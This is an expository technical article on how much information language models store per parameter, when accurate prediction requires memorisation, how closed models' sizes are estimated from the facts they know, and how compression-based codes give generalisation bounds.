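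Another experiment separated memory from retrieval. The models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what followed it. When the short sequence came after the string, the models with a fixed-size state did badly on strings longer than those in training, since they would have had to store the whole string. When it came first, they could ignore whatever didn't match, and they handled longer strings perfectly. As in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, the memory has to hold so much because the model finds out what it needs only after it has seen the data.

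Jelassi and colleagues then compared Mamba models with transformers called Pythia, which other developers had trained on the same text. The models had up to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general, but the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model at finding a number in a phone book with at least 70 entries and at copying passages of ordinary text. When the words were in random order, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba model failed to copy any passage of 300 tokens.

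These results support Sharan and colleagues' warning about average loss, since exact recall matters for only a few tokens in ordinary text. However, the experiments are from 2024 and cover small models and an early version of Mamba. Attention also has weaknesses. Jelassi and colleagues cite the task of tracking a single changing value over a long sequence, on which recurrent networks generalise easily and transformers don't.

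### Hybrid designs

Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining a fixed state for most of the processing with some attention for looking things up. Kimi Linear, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has three fixed-state layers for every attention layer. Only the attention layers store keys and values for every token, so the store is about a quarter as large as it would be if all the layers used attention.

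This reduces memory only by a constant factor, because the remaining attention layers still store something for every token. The hybrid therefore satisfies the L2M condition and can in principle copy any string that fits in its context. But its memory grows in proportion to the text, faster than a power law with an exponent below one requires. If the attention layers cover only a recent window, the total memory is fixed again, and the limits on copying apply again.

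The slides for *L2M* leave open whether a model could match the growth of language more closely, with a history state that grows only slightly faster than $L^\beta$ and computation that grows only slightly faster than $L$. Such a model would have to discard most of its input before later text revealed which details mattered. The counting argument rules this out for arbitrary strings, but a power law with an exponent below one leaves it possible for ordinary text. Even then, optimal prediction could need far more memory than the amount of shared information.

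## How many bits parameters hold, and when prediction requires memorisation

The number of bits a model's parameters can hold is hard to measure by training the model on ordinary text. If the model gives a high probability to a sentence from its training data, it may have stored the sentence, or it may have learned enough general patterns of English to predict it.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

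Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got around this problem by training transformers on random strings, where there is nothing general to learn. Each string has 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. If a trained model's probabilities encode a string in 104 bits, its parameters must contain 600 bits about that string.

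For $N$ strings, the number of memorised bits is

$$704N - \text{code length of the } N \text{ strings}.$$

A model memorises a small set of strings completely. As the set gets larger, the total amount it memorises eventually stops growing. Morris and colleagues define the model's capacity as the largest amount it memorises across all set sizes.

They trained GPT-2-style models with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters for a million steps each. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits. With 16-bit parameters, the average over 16 model shapes was 3.51 bits per parameter, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. With 32-bit parameters, the average was 3.83, so doubling the number of bits used for each parameter increased capacity by only 9%.

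These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that would store the most information. The only certain upper bound is the size of the model file, which is 16 or 32 bits per parameter.

### Why other tasks give other numbers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier measured capacity by inventing people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and writing short biographies of each in many different wordings. Given the number of options for each attribute, one person's details carry about 48 bits, and the name adds several more. They then calculated the fewest bits that could account for a model's accuracy on these facts. After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters can hold the names and details of about 3.7 million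 people.

"Enough training" means about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, models stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, raised this to half.

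The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably reflects a difference in the models' tasks. The models trained on random strings saw each string in the same form every time. The models trained on biographies saw the facts in varied wording and learned them in a form they could use to answer questions, which may take more capacity than reciting a fixed string.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small two-layer transformers to give random labels to pairs of numbers and found that they stored only about 0.785 bits per parameter. The model has just one label to store for each pair, worth around 7 bits, whereas with a random string it has something to store at all 64 positions. This may partly explain the low figure, along with differences in architecture and training.

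How much a model stores also depends on how long it trains. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) took a model with 2.2 million parameters, already trained on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned it on random strings of the same kind. When they updated all the parameters, the model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the total was still rising slightly.

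They mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of new parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on their size and where they were attached. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one attached to the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per parameter, and the one attached to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06.

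A fixed part of the network can also limit what the trained part can store. An adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer capped every token's probability at about 2%. When Tan, Du and Feng added one trainable number to rescale the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

The number of bits counted as memorised also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose uniform coding takes 704 bits for each random string. A model encodes 50 strings in 4 bits each, but is so overconfident on another 50 that it needs 1,000 bits for each. It saves 35,000 bits on the first group and loses 14,800 on the second. Tan, Du and Feng would count 35,000 memorised bits, because they score a string as zero if the model makes it longer. Song and Ye would count 20,200, because they subtract the losses. The higher figure is reasonable, since a sender could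 use one extra bit per string to indicate whether it was encoded with the model or with uniform coding.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan, Du and Feng | Random strings, all parameters fine-tuned | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Tan, Du and Feng | Random strings, LoRA adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 |
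| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts, 1,000 exposures each | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts, 100 exposures each | about 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

The number of bits a parameter holds depends on the training procedure and the task. The figures come mostly from small models trained to store as much as possible. Some trained networks can be described with short codes, which shows that ordinary training can use far less of the capacity. The training objective also affects how much a model stores. Tan, Du and Feng planted two-digit secrets in the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the answers, stored 92% of the secrets' bits. Reinforcement learning, which only rewarded the model's own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance.

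### When the data exceed the capacity

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. A good language model needs around 2 bits to encode a typical token of English. So even if Llama 3 used all its capacity for memorisation, it could store only about a thousandth of the unpredictable part of its training text.

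A capacity of 29 billion bits still leaves a lot of room for selected passages. The best model in Tan, Li and Shen's comparison needed 0.56 bits per byte for encyclopedia articles. At that rate, a novel of 600,000 bytes takes about 340,000 bits. A model with that capacity could hold about 85,000 such novels if it could somehow predict English that well without using any of the capacity.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages cut into sequences of 64 tokens, with duplicates removed. They measured memorisation as how many fewer bits a model needed to encode a training sequence than a reference model trained on much more data. The loss on new text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded that capacity, a pattern called double descent. They suggest that a model without enough room to store examples separately has to store what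 they have in common, which also helps it predict new text.

With enough training data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula for how well an attacker can tell from a model's loss whether an example was in its training data. The formula predicts that, with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, the attacker does no better than guessing on an average example. Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. But web data contain many repeated passages, and a model has more opportunity to memorise these.

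Models can also generalise when they still have room to memorise, however. Song and Ye studied grokking, in which a network reaches high accuracy on its training data long before it does well on new data. Their task was division modulo a prime number. Many models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers generalised without any delay.

The speed of memorisation explained this better. On random labels, memorisation took about $12\,e^{11.1f}$ passes through the data, where $f$ is the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels take up. Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100. A model only slightly larger than it needs to be to memorise the data therefore memorises so slowly that it learns the general rule first. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule, though the match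 was not exact.

### Rare cases that a model has to memorise

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model needs to memorise to predict many kinds of data well. He defined a learning algorithm as memorising an example's label if the trained model gets the example right but would probably have got it wrong without that example in the training data.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species in a collection of photographs. Many are so rare that the training data contains only one example of each. He also assumes that a model can't infer the right label for that example from the other subpopulations.

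Suppose half of all photographs show one of 10,000 rare bird species, each appearing in 1 in 20,000 photographs, and a learner trains on 20,000 photographs. About 3,700 of the rare species then appear exactly once in the training set, and these species make up 18% of future photographs. The learner has to memorise the labels of these single examples, instead of ignoring them as possible noise, to do better than guessing on that 18%. It also has to be able to recognise another bird of the same species.

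In general, each such label that the model fails to fit raises its expected error by the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once, which is 1 in 20,000 here. The argument therefore depends on how common these subpopulations are. If the rare half of the photographs were spread over 10 million species, nearly all of the roughly 10,000 rare training examples would still be the only ones of their species. But those species would account for only 0.05% of future photographs, so memorising them would barely reduce the error.

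Memorisation improves prediction when many subpopulations each have a frequency of around one over the number of training examples. Feldman points out that image and text datasets often have long-tailed distributions of this kind. But a single example isn't enough to show whether its label is correct, and *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) explains that mislabelled examples look statistically the same during training as useful examples of rare subpopulations. A learner therefore can't memorise the useful examples without also memorising the mislabelled ones.

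*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test this theory on language tasks. Removing the most memorised training examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This supports Feldman's theory, though the most memorised examples could also be more informative for other reasons. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory to new combinations of rare features. A model that has memorised two rare features from separate examples can sometimes handle both together, even if no training example combined them, so memorisation can help with cases outside the subpopulations those examples came from.

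### Memorising irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem only requires a model to store labels, which can be short. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks where a near-optimal learner must store almost everything about many of its training examples, including details that turn out to be useless.

In one of their tasks, each example is a string of $d$ bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster has a hidden set of positions where all its members have the same values. The remaining bits are drawn independently and uniformly at random for each example. The learner sees labelled examples and must then assign new strings to the right clusters. If it has seen only one member of a cluster, it can't tell which bits are fixed.

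Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, each cluster fixes 140 of them, and the learner has one example from each of 3,700 clusters. A new string typically agrees with the example from its own cluster in 570 positions, and with any other example in about 500. The chance that any of the other examples agrees in 570 or more is only about 2%. If the learner had kept only half the bits of each example, the new string would typically agree with the right example in 285 of the 500 remaining positions, and we would expect three or four of the others to match at least as well. The learner therefore needs most of the bits, even though 86% of them are random noise.

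Brown and colleagues prove that, for suitable settings, any learner close enough to optimal retains on the order of $nd$ bits about its $n$ training examples. They count only information that remains once the source is known, which excludes each cluster's fixed values. The result holds for any learning algorithm and any type of model, but it requires many clusters with only one training example each, and few enough fixed bits that the learner needs the others too.

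With more examples of each cluster, the learner can find the fixed positions. After 20 examples from a cluster, the chance that even one of the 860 random positions has had the same value every time is less than 1 in 500. The learner can then discard the individual examples and store only the fixed positions and their values. The saving is small in this case, because the positions and values still take about 720 bits per cluster. But those bits describe the source, so they don't count as memorisation. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves that the required memorisation falls in this way for several simple classification problems as the number of examples grows.

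These tasks show that accurate prediction can require memorisation, but they don't show how much memorisation is needed to predict ordinary text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, states that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

### Fitting noisy data smoothly

Roughly $n$ parameters are enough for a network to fit $n$ training examples with arbitrary labels, but the resulting function may be so steep that a tiny change to an input changes the answer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth fit takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input.

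They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If a function with $p$ parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof is a counting argument. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points distributed uniformly on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ typically varies by only about $L/\sqrt d$, so the chance that it fits the noise in $n$ labels is around $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains only about $e^p$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for any of them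 to fit the noise.

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The formula gives about 47 million parameters for a smooth fit, compared with 60,000 for any fit. With only 60,000 parameters, the function would have to be about 28 times as steep. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest using this smaller effective dimension for $d$, which would considerably reduce the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit.

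The theorem also assumes that the labels contain real noise and that the parameters have limited size and affect the output in a controlled way. Without these limits on the parameters, a single parameter with enough digits could encode all the labels. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that even ordinary networks can fit $n$ labels with only about $\sqrt n$ parameters, but each parameter needs about $\sqrt n$ bits, so the total is still about $n$ bits. *The Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption about how the inputs spread out and proves a weaker bound for neural networks, $L \ge \sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $d$.

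The law of robustness is about fitting the training data, so it doesn't show that accurate prediction requires $nd$ parameters. A model can predict new examples well without fitting the noise. Large language models mostly can't fit it, since 0.002 bits of capacity per training token is far too little to reproduce the random part of their data.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If each parameter can hold only a few bits, a model that knows many unrelated facts must have many parameters. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tried to estimate these sizes by asking the models obscure questions, such as when a small museum opened or which field a little-known computer scientist works in.

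Li used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. In the revised version of his study, he scored 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score over the tiers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li fitted a straight line to score against the logarithm of size and used the line to estimate closed models' sizes from their scores.

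This method assumes that closed models follow the same line as open ones, and doesn't count the bits that a model stores. Even at 10 bits per answer, 1,400 answers contain only 14,000 bits, which would fit in a few thousand parameters. A difference of just 5 percentage points in score doubles the estimated size.

When Li predicted the size of each open model from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 14% of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than 1 trillion parameters, so the real uncertainty above that size is larger.

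The first version of the study had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found two main problems. Li penalised wrong answers, but his code raised any negative tier score to zero, although he wrote in the paper that it didn't. This raised small models' scores the most, because they guess more, so the line became flatter and the estimates for the best models were inflated. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers had the same name. With both problems corrected, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They didn't consider this figure reliable either.

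In his reply, Li reported that reasonable choices of scoring rule and reference models gave estimates of 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. He agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days with AI agents, without outside review. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions.

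Refusals still lower the estimates, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit for what it knows. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

Another of Li's findings held up better. Among open models of the same size, newer ones knew no more obscure facts than older ones, although they did much better on reasoning tests. Sturgeon and Chan tried several ways to overturn this result, but failed. We would expect this result if parameters have a limited capacity for facts that can't be worked out from other facts, but it doesn't show how close the models are to that limit.

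Li also found that total size predicted knowledge better than active size in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sturgeon and Chan note that the active sizes covered a narrow range, which exaggerates the difference. Still, the result fits Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments, where ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much as mixture-of-experts models that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

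*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from its memorisation of famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić gave models short fragments of 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and checked whether they could supply the next word. Almost every large training set contains these texts, so differences in training data should matter less. For 19 ordinary open models, the estimates were all within a factor of two of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only lower bounds, which were all correct but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

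Nikolić's lower bound for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is 111 billion parameters, while Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion, with an interval from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. The two results are compatible but leave a wide range of possible sizes.

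## How small a trained network can be compressed, and what that guarantees

Ordinary training may use only part of a network's capacity, so a trained network may have a description much shorter than its parameter file. A short enough description guarantees that the network does almost as well on new data as on its training data. Such guarantees became more interesting when older theories proved unable to explain why large networks generalise.

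In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. One network had 1.65 million parameters, or 33 per image. Trained on the correct labels without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting, it classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings. It again got every training label right, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, no better than guessing. A larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes.

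Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data, by measuring how flexible the whole family of possible models is. Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same family, but the gap was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other, so no measure that depends only on the architecture can explain the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also observes that these networks generalise well even though their family of possible models is not simple.

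(Training on random labels isn't entirely useless. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks still pick up properties of the images, which can help or hurt when they later train on real labels.)

### The Occam bound

A different approach is to measure the complexity of the particular model that training finds. Suppose that, before any data arrive, someone fixes a code that gives every possible model a binary codeword, with no codeword forming the beginning of another. Let $L$ be the number of bits in the trained model's codeword, $n$ the number of independent training examples, and $\Delta$ the range of the loss. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

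$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) states the bound in this form. The bound is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

The proof starts with a single model chosen before the data arrive. Its training error is an average over $n$ independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average falls short of the true error by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}$. The inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training favours models whose training error happens to be low. The proof therefore covers all the models at once using the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

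We allow each model a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-L}$, so models with longer codewords get smaller allowances. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2} = \delta\,2^{-L}$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square-root term in the bound. The allowances add up to at most $\delta$, which we can see by considering repeated tosses of a fair coin. The tosses begin with a given $L$-bit codeword with probability $2^{-L}$, and they can't begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model stays within its margin, including the one that training selects.

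With 10 million examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ of 5%, a model of one million bits has a gap of at most about 0.19. For a network with 100 million parameters at 4 bits each, or 400 million bits, the formula gives 3.7, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only below about 2.9 bits of model per training example, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would require a model of fewer than 3,000 bits.

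The formula doesn't include the parameter count, so a huge network with a short description still gets a good guarantee. A network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes needs a description of at least about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the images could use the network to recover the labels. For that length the formula gives 1.07, so the bound correctly allows complete failure on new images. A network trained on real labels may have a much shorter description, but someone has to find that description to get the better guarantee.

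One must fix the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, one could assign a one-bit codeword to whatever model training produced, the same loophole Shalizi noted in two-part codes.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the idea to a model drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the training data. They replace $L$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and a distribution $P$ fixed in advance, plus small extra terms. Suppose $P$ is spread evenly over $2^{20}$ models, and $Q$ over $2^8$ of them that all fit the data. Specifying one model takes 20 bits, but the divergence is only 12 bits, because any of the 256 good models will do. The guarantee applies to the average error of models drawn from $Q$.

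### Coding the parameters

The most obvious description of a network is its parameter file, but this is usually very long. Chinchilla's was about 140 times the size of the Wikipedia text that Delétang and colleagues compressed with it. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found a similar problem with image labels. Sending the CIFAR-10 training labels to someone who already has the images takes 166,000 bits without a model. The 32-bit parameters of a good classifier take more than 428 million bits, and still more than 14 million after pruning and rounding.

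Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the description by restricting what training could change. They set the network's parameters to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only $w$, and a random seed can reproduce everything else. They also rounded each number in $w$ to one of a few shared values, learned during training, and gave the more common values shorter codes. If $w$ has 1,000 numbers, with seven shared values and an average of 2 bits per number, their formula gives 2,184 bits for the whole network, however many parameters it has.

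For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. They could guarantee an error of at most 11.6% on new digits, compared with 46% for an earlier compression method. The bound was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The previous ImageNet bound was 96.5%, from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which described its own bounds as far from tight.

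Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether their bounds depend on structure in the data. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the error bound was 100% for every length of $w$ they tried. A short $w$ couldn't fit the labels, and a $w$ long enough to fit them made the network's description longer than the training labels. On ordinary images, a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns across the whole picture, was easier to compress than a fully connected network with the same number of parameters. The convolutional network lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels.

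The description can be shorter still if the network starts from parameters trained on other images, because the code then only has to describe the changes. Starting from parameters trained on ImageNet reduced the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, but that bound doesn't explain how the network learned from ImageNet. Bounds that use part of the training set to choose the starting point have the same limitation. They reached 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but Lotfi and colleagues showed that they amount to little more than testing an already trained network on held-out images.

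*Position* (2025), a critique of many proposed measures of generalisation, argues that even a tight compression bound needn't explain why the original network generalises. If the compressed network makes many errors on the training data, the bound may reflect the compression method more than the original network. This seems a serious problem for the ImageNet result. With a description of about 46 kilobytes and 1.28 million training images, the Occam bound adds about 0.32 to the training error, so most of the 93.5% probably comes from errors the compressed network already makes on its training images. The critique also found that the complexity term in these bounds hardly changed with the size of the training set, although a good measure should reflect how more data makes the problem easier.

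### The prequential code

A prequential code transmits the data and a trained network without describing the network's parameters. As with the compressor nncp, the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks, and both train their copies on each batch of data as soon as the receiver has decoded it. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. The length of the message is the sum of the losses on all the batches, each measured before training on that batch, which is the area under the loss curve.

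Blier and Ollivier used this method to send the CIFAR-10 labels, retraining the network only at certain points to save time. The message took 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the number needed without a model, and was enough to reproduce a classifier with 93.3% accuracy on test images.

| Code for the CIFAR-10 labels | Bits, including the model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 166,000 | 10% |
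| 32-bit parameters | more than 428 million | 92.9% |
| Pruned and rounded parameters | more than 14 million | 93.3% |
| Parameters in a random subspace | more than 92,800 | 70% |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The 45,300 bits don't include the training procedure, which the sender and receiver share in advance. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete description of the data has to include the procedure. The receiver also needs the training images, so this message can't be used as a codeword in the Occam bound, where the code has to be independent of the training data.

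With text, the message is self-contained but much too long to be a good description of the model. Suppose a language model has a loss of 8 bits per token on its first million tokens, 5 bits on the next 9 million, and 4 bits on the remaining 90 million. The prequential code takes 413 million bits. The finished model, with a loss of 4 bits per token, could encode the same text in 400 million. Most of the message therefore describes unpredictable details of the text rather than what the model learned.

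Researchers often subtract the second figure from the first and treat the remaining 13 million bits as the model's own description length. This difference is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates it with blocks of data that grow exponentially, to avoid retraining the model for every example. Finzi and colleagues use it to compare datasets in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. But the difference is only an estimate. There is no 13-million-bit message from which a receiver could reconstruct the model, so the Occam bound doesn't apply to it.

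### Bounds for language models

The Occam bound assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. One solution is to treat each document as a single example. But language models can have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this requires extreme compression. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers had to shrink models by a factor of more than 100 to get a useful bound this way, which severely reduced the models' performance.

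A later approach treats each token as a data point and keeps its context fixed. Finzi and colleagues improved the resulting bound so that its largest term grows in proportion to the model's description length per token, instead of the square root of that length. For a model of $L$ bits trained on $D$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, the guaranteed gap in loss is approximately

$$C\ln V + (\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C, \qquad C \approx \frac{L\ln 2}{D},$$

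where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The gap is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. If the code describes a rounded version of the model, the bound also has to include the increase in training loss from rounding. Strictly, it applies to a model whose predictions include a small uniform probability for every token, which prevents a single surprising token from causing an enormous loss.

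In an example from Finzi and colleagues with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the generalization gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. This bound is far above the gaps developers observe, but it is still informative, since uniform guessing has a loss of about 11 nats and the training loss is around 2.

The guarantee only compares the loss on the actual training tokens with the expected loss if the source drew new tokens after the same contexts. It doesn't directly bound the loss on new documents, whose contexts the model has never seen.

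Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, with parameters rounded to 4 bits. The models were roughly compute-optimal, with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The bound improved with model size, partly because larger models lost less accuracy when rounded. But the largest term couldn't shrink, because $C$ is the same for every model with 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter.

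The prequential estimate suggested that larger models contain less information per parameter. If the gap between a model's loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the amount of training data, the area between the loss curve and the final loss grows as $D^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.37$, a value from earlier scaling research, ten times as much data yields only about 4.3 times as much information. For the Pythia models, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters.

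At the sizes tested, however, the estimate was longer than the 4-bit parameter file. The fitted curve gives about 19 bits per parameter at one billion parameters and drops below 4 bits only at around 20 to 30 billion. The estimate also isn't an actual code, so the result was more a prediction of better compression than a guarantee.

### How the requential code works

In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues published the requential code, which avoids the main problem with the prequential code. The prequential code has to reproduce the exact training data, even though any other data with the same distribution would train a similar model, and some of those data take far fewer bits to describe. The requential code uses two models, a student that the receiver will reconstruct and a stronger teacher that only the sender has. The teacher is usually trained on real data.

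1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained students, the same training procedure and the same random seed.
2. The seed determines a numbered list of candidate batches, all drawn from the student's own probabilities.
3. The sender selects one candidate by a rule that uses both models' probabilities. The rule ensures that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution, although every candidate came from the student.
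4. The sender transmits the number of the selected candidate.
5. The receiver uses the seed to regenerate that batch. Both sides train their students on it and return to step 2.

At the end, the receiver has the trained student without ever having had the teacher or any real data. If the teacher and the student give the same probabilities, the sender can always choose the first candidate, and the message costs almost nothing. If they disagree, the expected length of the message is at most

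$$K + 2\log_2(1+K) + 5.21 \text{ bits},$$

where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole batches.

For example, suppose each batch consists of 1,000 independent symbols, and the student gives the symbol A a probability of ½ while the teacher gives it ¾. Sending a particular batch from the teacher takes about 811 bits, even with a code designed for the teacher's probabilities. The divergence is only 189 bits, so sending the number of a selected candidate takes at most about 209 bits. The extra terms become negligible for large batches.

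The total length is therefore close to the sum of the divergences over training, which is roughly the area between the student's and the teacher's loss curves. If the teacher's loss is on average 0.1 bits per token lower than the student's, 100 million tokens add about 10 million bits, no matter how unpredictable the text is.

The teacher needs to be far enough ahead of the student to teach it something, but not so far that the code becomes long. Qiu and colleagues use a teacher with the same architecture as the student and average its parameters over recent training steps to remove random fluctuations. From time to time, they replace the teacher with a copy of the student and train that copy on real data until it is as good as the old teacher. The new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's than the old teacher's were, which shortens the rest of the code.

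Nobody has transmitted a large model this way, because the search for a suitable candidate would take far too long. If the divergence averages 0.05 bits per token, it comes to about 26,000 bits for a batch of half a million tokens, and the sender would have to search through around $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Smaller blocks would make the search easier but the message longer.

Qiu and colleagues instead calculate how long the message would be. They draw batches directly from the teacher, train the student on them and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the actual message would almost certainly be within 1% of the calculated length. Calculating the length is enough for a generalisation bound, because the union bound only requires that the codeword exists.

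### Larger models with shorter descriptions

Qiu and colleagues first compared the codes on models with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. It was shorter than a file storing the model's parameters at 4 bits each, while the prequential code was longer than the original file, which stored them at 32 bits each.

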